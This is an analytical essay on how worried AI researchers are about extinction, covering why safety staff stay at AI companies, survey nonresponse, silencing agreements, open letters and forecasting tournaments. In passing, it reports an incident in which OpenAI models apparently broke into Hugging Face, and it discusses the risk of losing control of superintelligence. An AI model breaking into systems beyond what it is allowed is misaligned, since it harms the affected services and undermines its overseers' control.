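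The Financial Times article appeared two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when journalists had good reason to look for other distressed AI researchers. The newspaper probably would not have reported similar absences at a tax office, so the article doesn't help us judge how unusual these absences were.

The institute could settle some of this by publishing the number of working days it loses to stress each month per 100 staff. Comparing that rate with the rate in the rest of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would show whether it is unusual, and comparing it with earlier years would show whether it is rising. Because the institute is small, it might have to combine several months of figures to avoid identifying anyone.

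Staff could be unwell even if absence were low. People who feel they mustn't slow down may keep working when they are ill, and at AI companies some will resign, as Pham did, without appearing in the sick leave figures. An anonymous staff survey could show whether people still at work are struggling. The British civil service already runs one every year, with questions about workload, control over work and anxiety. Adding a question about fear of what AI can do would let the institute check whether the staff under most strain are the most frightened, have the tightest deadlines, or both.

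## Researchers who think catastrophe possible and keep building AI

Some researchers who think AI could kill everyone neither burn out nor resign. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models to explain their behavior. In a video released in September 2026, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The nonprofit Palisade Research collected the video along with others from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Jerusalem Post.

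A year earlier, Nanda wouldn't give a number. He told 80,000 Hours that people give too much weight to prominent researchers' estimates, and that being good at interpretability didn't make him good at forecasting. He also thought the exact figure hardly mattered for deciding what to do, because the danger was plausible enough to prepare for anyway. He may have become more worried since then, or just more willing to say so.

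In September 2025, Nanda explained why he stays in his job, in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Safety researchers should take public stance*. He wrote that anyone very worried about existential risk should join a company building AGI only if they think that, all things considered, this will reduce the risk. He thinks his own job "is good for the world" because of his research and because he can push the company in safer directions. He does not campaign for a ban on AGI because he doubts that governments would agree to one or carry it out well.

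He also enjoys the work. After university he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but he took a year out to do three AI safety internships and didn't much like any of them. Interpretability was the first safety work he found fun. He told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't spend every day on something he didn't enjoy, even if it was the best thing for the world.

### If careful people stop, careless people will carry on

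Joe Carlsmith, who spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Before he started, he wrote that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might be the company responsible. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

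An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities (making models more powerful) gave a similar reason in the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*. The employee was about 70% confident that a worldwide halt to AI progress lasting decades would be better than the current course. Without such a halt, the employee thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but saw the resulting faster progress as a downside. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way, but compared those rivals to "defect-bot", a player in game theory that always betrays its partner.

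Every company can use this reason, whether or not its work lowers the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful company and a careless one both hold back, and 20% if the careless one races alone. By joining the race, the careful company might lower the risk to 15% by finishing first or setting a good example. It might also raise the risk to 25% by making its rival hurry. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin writes that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they believe the company's presence at the frontier is good on balance, and he insists that they are wrong.

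With either set of numbers, the best outcome is for both companies to hold back, so anyone who relies on this reason should also be trying to end the race. Carlsmith accepts this and wants Anthropic to support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they are trapped by each other's choices. He thinks a company doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

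### Access to the strongest models

Nanda mainly argues that people inside a company can get safety methods into use when outsiders can't. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of a monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime. Academic researchers often don't check how frequently such a monitor blocks innocent users, but no company will deploy one that blocks them often. His team knows to check, can test the monitor on the company's own models, and can write the code for it. He once assumed that someone at the company would already be working on any safety measure worth adopting, but found that this was often untrue because everyone was busy with other things.

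Paul Christiano, another researcher with a high risk estimate, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote at the time that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) adds that he sees a meaningful risk of this "in the very near term". He is not building AI himself, but he has decided he can do more about the danger from inside one of the companies building it.

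But researchers can sometimes get access without joining a company. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before their release. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thinks many researchers have more freedom outside the companies, and that technical people who join hoping to steer big decisions often lack the time and political skills to do it. When the interviewer put this to Nanda, he agreed there was some truth in it, and said that most safety staff at DeepMind have an impact by doing research that supports a few senior people who know how to get things changed.

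That influence can also shrink. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that before she left in 2024, teams were becoming more cut off from one another and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Someone who joined to have influence would then have lost their reason for staying, perhaps without noticing when.

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* raises a more basic objection, that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into better products. Nanda agrees with the premise. He thinks safety work that does nothing to make models more useful is probably bad, because safety work aims for models that do what people want, and customers want that too. He judges a piece of work by whether it helps safety more than it helps AI progress in general. This test is sensible but hard to apply. His view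 also means that he is helping to build AI, even though his job is to make it safer.

Staying at an AI company can also keep researchers quiet about their worries. In the LessWrong discussion, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that when researchers at these companies sound cheerful in public to protect their influence, officials conclude that the experts have things under control. Nanda agreed that this was a real downside and that people who had watched him on a podcast might get the wrong impression. He thought it was worth accepting, partly because he doubted that speaking out would achieve much. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees of AI companies were willing to ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down.

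Ten months later, 1,134 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked only for ways to slow down, so Nanda's prediction may still be right. But he had also played down how much a group of employees could achieve by speaking publicly, and the response to the letter makes that view harder to defend. By the following September, he was giving his own estimate on video.

### Do the benefits justify the risk?

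An OpenAI employee in the same discussion felt good about accelerating AI capabilities because the technology helps people, and opposed a pause for the same reason. The employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was "tiny". The employee argued that killing everyone is very hard, that few people want to do it, and that many will work to prevent it.

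This reason depends on the low estimate. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, while a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. By that count, removing the danger completely would justify a delay of up to 13 years, and reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would justify about 16 months. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, removing it completely would justify a delay of only seven weeks.

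The assumption that AI could end all death is very generous to the case for speed, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. So at Nanda's estimate, it is hard to justify racing ahead by its benefits unless delay would barely reduce the risk. Nanda doesn't argue that the benefits justify racing ahead, and Carlsmith explicitly rejects that argument, saying that the benefits of advanced AI, though serious, do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence.

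Building AI that might cause a catastrophe also raises a problem of consent. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because passengers can choose not to fly but people can't opt out of the risk from AI. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, yet he took a job at one that he believes is doing so.

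### One person among thousands

An engineer at a company with more than 5,000 staff can reasonably think that if they resign, the company will hire someone equally good and release its next model no later than it would have otherwise. This may be true of most resignations. When Jacob Coxon resigned, many people read his post, but even his resignation evidently changed what people were talking about more than what the companies were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in the month he left, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

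The argument also conflicts with the one about influence. If a researcher is too unimportant for their departure to matter, they are probably too unimportant to make the company much safer by staying. Both claims can be true only if the person can do good quietly from inside and nobody outside would listen to them. The head of a safety team may be able to do good quietly, but people outside would probably listen to them. Soares told Nanda that a public resignation over what researchers were allowed to say would make news and make it easier for others to speak. Nanda doubted that it would attract as much attention as earlier departures from OpenAI had.

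If 500 researchers quit, that might make a difference even where a single resignation would not. The Anthropic employee who would quit if enough people elsewhere felt the same way has described a problem that workers in other industries solve with conditional pledges. Each person promises to act only once a certain number of others have made the same promise. With such a pledge, nobody would have to resign alone, and the companies would learn how many of their staff were serious about quitting.

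### When a good reason is also a convenient one

All these reasons allow researchers to keep interesting, prestigious and very well-paid jobs. The reasons could be correct, but we should expect researchers to accept them on weaker evidence than they would need to accept a reason for leaving. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that former staff of the leading companies generally have strong career prospects and find it easy to raise money for start-ups, though a future AI disaster could damage their reputations.

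Status matters too. Nanda recalled that meeting established researchers, and finding that they were sane people with a "legible, high status job", helped him imagine a career in AI safety. Staff in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Even someone who joined to urge caution may gradually come to want the success their colleagues admire.

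Nanda says he finds it a bit hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. Carlsmith lists the same problem among his reasons for doubt, along with the effects of a salary and company shares. He has arranged to write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

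It is less clear that money leads people to underestimate the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff usually have the most shares, so if money lowered their estimates of the risk, we might expect them to be less concerned. However, Marks was giving an impression, not survey results, and some of Anthropic's most senior people founded the company because of such concerns. If the pattern is real, self-interest may affect what people decide to do about the risk more than how big they think it is. For example, an executive who sincerely puts the risk at 20% could also sincerely believe that staying in the job is the best response.

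Nanda was about 14 when he read about AI safety and found the arguments convincing, so his belief in the danger can't have come from his employer. His belief that working at Google DeepMind reduces the danger is harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without him.

One way to distinguish a reason from an excuse is to ask what would make the person leave. The Anthropic employee and Carlsmith each named a condition. Carlsmith would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write publicly as much as he wants. Nanda's condition is that his job must reduce existential risk overall. This is the right condition in principle, but he could go on believing that his job met it for a very long time. Nanda had persuaded Josh Engels to abandon a doctorate and join his team, and Engels later left for METR. They had worked on the same problem at the same company, and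 both put the danger at 10% or more.

### Work as a calling

Fear can make a job feel more worthwhile. On a podcast with Spencer Greenberg, the 80,000 Hours host Luisa Rodriguez said she had felt a kind of high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously and had a chance to help. She also found the ideas as interesting as a good science fiction novel. She felt awkward about having enjoyed it, but therapists who treat people in the field told her the experience was common.

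Greenberg wasn't surprised. He said people find it very attractive to have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. It gives them something meaningful to work on and connects them to others who share the idea. He added that many other kinds of special knowledge have the same attraction. The excitement is therefore no evidence that the danger is real, and people can feel it alongside the fear.

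Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson examined the drawbacks of such meaningful work in *The Call of the Wild* (2009), a study of zookeepers. They interviewed American keepers, many of whom felt they were made for the job, and tested the resulting hypotheses in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling identified more with their work and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoos to a higher standard.

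The belief that makes work meaningful also leads people to make sacrifices for it. Zookeepers who think their animals need them in particular will find it satisfying to feed the animals and wrong to go home while one is ill, and a manager who knows this can get away with paying them less. Carlsmith's account of his new job is similar. He thinks that his background makes him especially well suited to designing Claude's character and that the stakes are enormous. Part of him was excited to start, but another part felt heavier because he didn't think humanity was ready for the task.

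Zookeepers earn little, so their willingness to stay is a sign of commitment, but leading AI companies pay so well that staying doesn't show whether a researcher feels called to the work. Unpaid sacrifices, such as lost weekends, are slightly better evidence, though ambitious people make those too. Bunderson and Thompson's survey also can't rule out that some keepers came to see the job as a calling because they had already given up so much for it.

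A sense of calling may also affect people's risk estimates. If a safety specialist's estimate fell from 20% to 0.1%, their job would seem much less important, even though the change would be good news for humanity. The incentive is more mixed for someone who works on capabilities, because a high estimate makes the work seem momentous but also harder to defend.

### Children and savings

The evidence on how the worry affects researchers' private lives is anecdotal. Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some people in the field have to decide whether to have children soon, delay or not have them at all. She said this was because the next few years might be the most important of their careers, not because a child might have no future. Surgeons and barristers also delay having children for their careers, so a survey would have to ask why researchers delay, not just whether they do.

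The best-known example of someone not saving for retirement because of AI risk is Soares, who told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't expect the world to be around. But he is far more pessimistic than Nanda, and he doesn't build AI. Someone with Nanda's estimate of 10% would have up to a 90% chance of still needing a pension. At 5%, the typical estimate among published researchers, the risk of extinction is hardly a reason to save less.

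Worry about AI could even make people save more. A researcher who expects machines to take over their job has good reason to save while they still have a salary, and Carlsmith wants enough financial security to be able to resign. If a survey found that AI company staff saved more than other engineers, the reason could be high pay, fear of unemployment or a plan to leave, so the finding would be weak evidence of how likely the staff thought extinction was.

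Researchers could fairly easily collect better evidence by adapting the question Nature asked climate scientists about major life decisions, although they would need to distinguish between reconsidering a decision and changing it.

### Risk estimates and job satisfaction

None of the main surveys of AI researchers has measured risk estimates and job satisfaction in the same people. AI Impacts, LEAP and the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked about probabilities but not about job satisfaction. Greenberg's team asked about strain and thoughts of leaving, but its published results include no risk estimates. We therefore don't know whether researchers who think catastrophe likely are more or less satisfied with their work than their colleagues.

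A simple correlation between worry and job satisfaction could easily mislead. Suppose 100 employees with high risk estimates rate their jobs out of ten. The fifty who can delay a dangerous release give an average of 8, and the fifty who can't give an average of 4, so the overall average is 6. If colleagues with low estimates also average 6, a survey would show no relationship between worry and satisfaction, even though worry had made half of the first group happier in their work and the other half less happy.

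Departures would distort the result further. If 30 of the 50 dissatisfied people resigned before the survey, the average among the remaining worried staff would rise from 6 to about 6.9, even though nobody had become happier. The company could then accurately report that its most worried employees were also its most satisfied. To avoid this, researchers would have to question people when they join and follow them after they leave, including those who, like Engels, go on to work on the same problem elsewhere.

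## How much weight these self-reports can bear

Almost everything known about worry among AI researchers comes from their own statements. How much to trust a statement depends on who made it, what they were asked, what they stood to gain or lose by answering, and whether their behaviour matches what they said.

| Evidence | Who answered | What they gave | Cost or gain | Behaviour on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
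| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% of the published researchers invited | A probability | $50 or a donation | None |
| University College London (UCL), 2024 | About 4% of the authors invited | Their biggest worry | Nothing | None |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts recruited to forecast | A probability | Up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes | None |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 invited specialists | A probability | Possibly standing among peers | Many work on the problem |
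| Greenberg's survey, 2026 | 60 to 110 volunteers | Problems ticked on a list | A little time | None, though 45% had considered cutting back or leaving |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,134 company staff on the first day | Support for a policy | Varied by employer | The signature |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | One researcher | A public warning | Lost unvested shares, gained a huge audience | Resigned |

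Surveys give better information than public acts about who responded, but weaker evidence of how people behave. A researcher who enters 5% on a form has little reason to lie but also little reason to think hard about the answer, and nobody knows what they did afterwards. Coxon is only one person, though he clearly meant what he said.

### What the silent 96% could change

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL reported how many researchers they invited to their survey, so we can work out how much nonresponse could skew the results. Of the 99,516 invited, 3,718 described their biggest worry, and about 126 of those (3.4%) named existential risk. We don't know what the other 95,798 would have written.

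The true share could be anywhere from 0.1% (126 out of 99,516), if none of the people who didn't respond would have named existential risk, to 96%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the data alone can't rule them out. The ordinary margin of error gives a range of about 2.8% to 4.0%, but it doesn't account for nonresponse.

To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the silent group. Let *p* be the share among people who answered (3.4%), *r* the fraction of invited people who answered (3.7%), and *k* the number of times as likely the silent group is to name existential risk. Then:

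true share = *p* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *k*)

If the researchers who did not answer would name existential risk at a third of the observed rate, the true share is 1.2%, and if they would name it at three times the observed rate, it is 9.9%. This fairly generous assumption gives a range of about 1% to 10%, or 1% to 9% if we start from the paper's rounded figure of 3%.

The factor of three is a judgment, and the true gap could be larger. When AI Impacts compared its respondents with non-respondents, the largest difference it found was that people in industry were about 1.6 times as common among non-respondents. The gap in opinion could be bigger than the gap in job type. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was "some self-selection bias" but don't estimate its size or direction. It could go either way, because people who fear extinction may be keener to answer questions about AI's risks, or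 they may be busy at companies and ignore an unpaid survey from a university.

We can be fairly confident that most researchers would not have put extinction first in 2024, but much less confident that the share was 3% rather than 1% or 8%. For a majority of everyone invited to name existential risk, nonrespondents would have to name it about 15 times as often as respondents did. For it to match malicious use, the most common worry, they would have to name it 3.2 times as often, even if malicious use stayed at 10.6%.

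A higher response rate helps less than one might expect. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey invited 18,459 people, so if we assume nothing about those who didn't answer, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

AI Impacts has a little useful evidence about the people who did not respond. In 2022, Katja Grace tried different logos on the survey invitations, including MIRI's, and every version had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She was also changing other parts of the email, so this was not a clean experiment, but a logo that attracted many worried people would probably have produced a noticeably higher rate.

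Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll in which something like 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is right, these people make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have given the lowest possible answer, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The median could change only if considerably more people declined because of their opinions than the poll suggested, or if the other non-respondents also differed from the respondents.

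### What a follow-up would add

A team could survey non-respondents directly by picking, say, 1,000 of them at random, offering them a good deal of money and asking them only the one question. AI Impacts suggests something similar for its own survey, paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 reply, and 20 of them name existential risk. The answers of the other 400 are still unknown, but they now represent only 40% of the silent group. If their rate of naming it is between a third and three times that of the 600, the true share is between about 2.5% and 6%, instead of between 1% and 10%. Sampling error would widen this range a little, because only 20 people named it. Even so, 600 answers from people who had refused once would be more useful than another 3,000 from people happy to take part.

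It is too late to follow up with researchers who ignored the 2024 survey email. They have since seen two more years of AI progress, so if their answers differed from those of the original respondents, the later date could explain the difference as easily as a difference between people who respond and people who don't. The follow-up has to be part of the next survey.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

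Even if a follow-up reaches people who didn't answer, respondents may still misrepresent how worried they are. Some have reasons to sound more worried than they are. A warning can attract an audience, as Coxon's did. A high risk estimate can earn respect at a gathering of safety specialists, and funders who regard AI as a major threat are more likely to pay for work that treats it as one. Companies may also welcome the publicity.

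Funding has attracted the most suspicion. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that some people in the field were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. That is some evidence of her fairness, but it is little help in judging how funding affects the people she surveys.

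Reasons for silence are easier to document, because OpenAI included one in its agreements with departing staff, which Vox revealed in May 2024. According to the Vox report quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

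OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. In the statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees saying it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to drop the ban from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

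Altman's answer doesn't solve the problem of counting worried staff, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Even after being released from the agreement, at least one former employee was unsure whether the ban on mentioning it still applied, and spoke only after asking OpenAI for permission. We therefore can't infer that people who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 were unworried.

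In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company staff complained in "A Right to Warn" that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. The share of signatories who stay anonymous is a rough guide to how risky people think it is to speak. In February 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees asked their own employers to refuse Pentagon demands over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. About half stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", 24% were anonymous.

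The comparison is crude because the letters differed in subject and in which companies' staff signed. But the pattern makes sense, since the February letter put pressure on the signatories' bosses, while the July letter was addressed to the government and had the bosses' support. OpenAI published a statement, reprinted by thezvi, agreeing that the world may one day need to pace AI development, so an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter was roughly agreeing with the company.

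The likely direction of the bias depends on the source. Safety specialists speaking to one another have some reason to overstate their worry. Employees who own company shares and report to a manager have some reason to understate it or say nothing, unless their company has already endorsed the worry. Anonymous surveys avoid most of these pressures, which is one reason to prefer them despite nonresponse.

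### Do they act as if they believe it?

We can't tell whether company leaders are sincerely worried about AI by watching them race to develop it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary while insisting that no company can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. An executive in that position would race whether their fear was real or pretended.

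A promise with a definite trigger is a better test. In its safety policy, OpenAI has pledged to pause development if risk reaches a level it calls "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan reported that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside safety experts thought the episode might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its researchers' access to it. These were actions rather than statements, and they presumably slowed some work, but they fell short of the promised pause. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the condition for pausing has been met.

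There is little evidence about individuals, but it is mostly consistent. Victoria Krakovna may not have meant her offhand 20% estimate in 2023 seriously, but she signed the pacing letter three years later. Neel Nanda and Joe Carlsmith also signed and stayed in their jobs, while Josh Engels signed and left his within two months. Resigning takes more commitment than signing a letter, so Engels and Coxon are the stronger cases, though even a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than of a particular risk estimate.

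### Does building AI make someone a good judge of the risk?

Researchers' answers can be sincere and still be wrong. Researchers know more than most people about what AI systems can do, but small changes to a question can shift their forecasts a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that median dates for two similar-sounding milestones in the AI Impacts survey, one of them the full automation of labour, were more than 69 years apart. The review also warns that surveys of AI experts may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner than their colleagues do, but it is unclear how that affects their estimates of catastrophe.

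The most serious attempt to test expert judgment on extinction was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100 and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them, argued in teams and revised them, and those who persuaded others earned money.

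The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilisation is rather than about AI.

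Hardly any participants changed their minds after months of sharing arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, since their views should have moved closer together. It would make more sense if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no result in their lifetime could prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

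Participants gave more mundane reasons. In the discussion of the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in a comment thread. A commenter also pointed to the dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nonresponse is therefore a problem here too, even though the format was far more demanding than a questionnaire.

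The tournament also asked people to predict one another's answers, as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that nobody can score yet. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That may reflect better judgment, but people often guess others' opinions from their own, which gives anyone with typical views an advantage.

### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups turn out to have underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly:

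| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This seems to favor the experts and the more worried side, but only narrowly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their forecasts on both were further off. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may expect technology in general to move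 quickly and have been lucky that AI did.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relationship with beliefs about extinction, with all correlations close to zero. The best short-run forecasters included people with high and low estimates of extinction risk, so their record gives no reason to prefer either.

### A worried group that forecast well

Epoch AI reviewed a different set of forecasts, which 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like extinction. If worry about AI came from exaggerating its progress, this group should have predicted more progress than actually occurred.

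| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
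| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their forecasts were too high on one benchmark and too low on the rest, though only slightly in two cases. Their revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure. So a person can be very worried about AI without exaggerating what it will do next year. The group most clearly overestimated public concern, which resembles the tournament's finding that worried people overestimate how much others share their worry.

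Forecasters who expected machines capable of any task by 2030 predicted a year of results about as well as those who expected them later. So even among people paying close attention, that year's results did little to show whose longer-term view was right.

### Why this settles little about extinction

An estimate of extinction risk combines at least two judgments: how likely very powerful AI is, and how likely it is to kill everyone once it exists. Benchmarks bear mainly on the first. Suppose a pessimist thinks powerful AI is 90% likely this century and would then have a 20% chance of causing extinction, which makes her overall estimate 18%. A sceptic puts the same probabilities at 30% and 1%, which makes his 0.3%. If several years of rapid progress convince him that powerful AI is 90% likely, his estimate triples to 0.9%, but hers is still twenty times as high. They now agree on how likely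 powerful AI is, but still disagree about whether such systems would try to harm people, whether anyone could stop them, and how hard it is to kill eight billion people.

Waiting to see whether the forecasts come true doesn't help much either. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 10%, spread evenly over the years, expects only a 0.7% chance of it in the next five. If humanity survives through the end of 2031, her forecast for that period will score almost as well as a forecast of zero. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to score either forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this difficulty before the tournament began, noting that the field has slow feedback and few good proxies for the outcome that matters.

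The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it does exist, both groups' reputations would suffer, the superforecasters' much more. That would be good evidence that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction rested partly on a mistake about timing, but it wouldn't show what the right estimate was.

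Expertise in building AI deserves most weight on questions about what systems can do now and in the next few years, and much less on whether they will end humanity, because nobody has a record of being right about that.

### Checking a headline

Five questions catch most of the errors in claims about how worried AI researchers are:

1. Who answered, and out of how many?
2. Did they give a probability, a top concern, a feeling or an opinion on policy?
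3. What could they gain or lose by answering as they did?
4. Have they done anything costly that fits the answer?
5. How different would the silent people have to be for the claim to fail?

According to the headline on Nolan's article about "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 AI workers wanted Washington's help with a plan for slowing AI down. The signatories included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and at the three companies with the most signatories they made up about 4% of staff on the first day. Signing expressed an opinion on policy, and some signatories did not think AI was dangerous yet. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both supported the idea, risked little by signing, while those at Meta perhaps risked more. A few signatories later gave up their jobs, but most have not made a comparable sacrifice.

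The evidence supports the headline, which reports only that these people asked for something. "Most AI workers want a way to slow down" would be true only if about 48% of the people who didn't sign agreed with those who did, which is quite possible, but nobody has checked. The letter doesn't support "1,200 AI workers fear extinction", because signers weren't asked whether they do.
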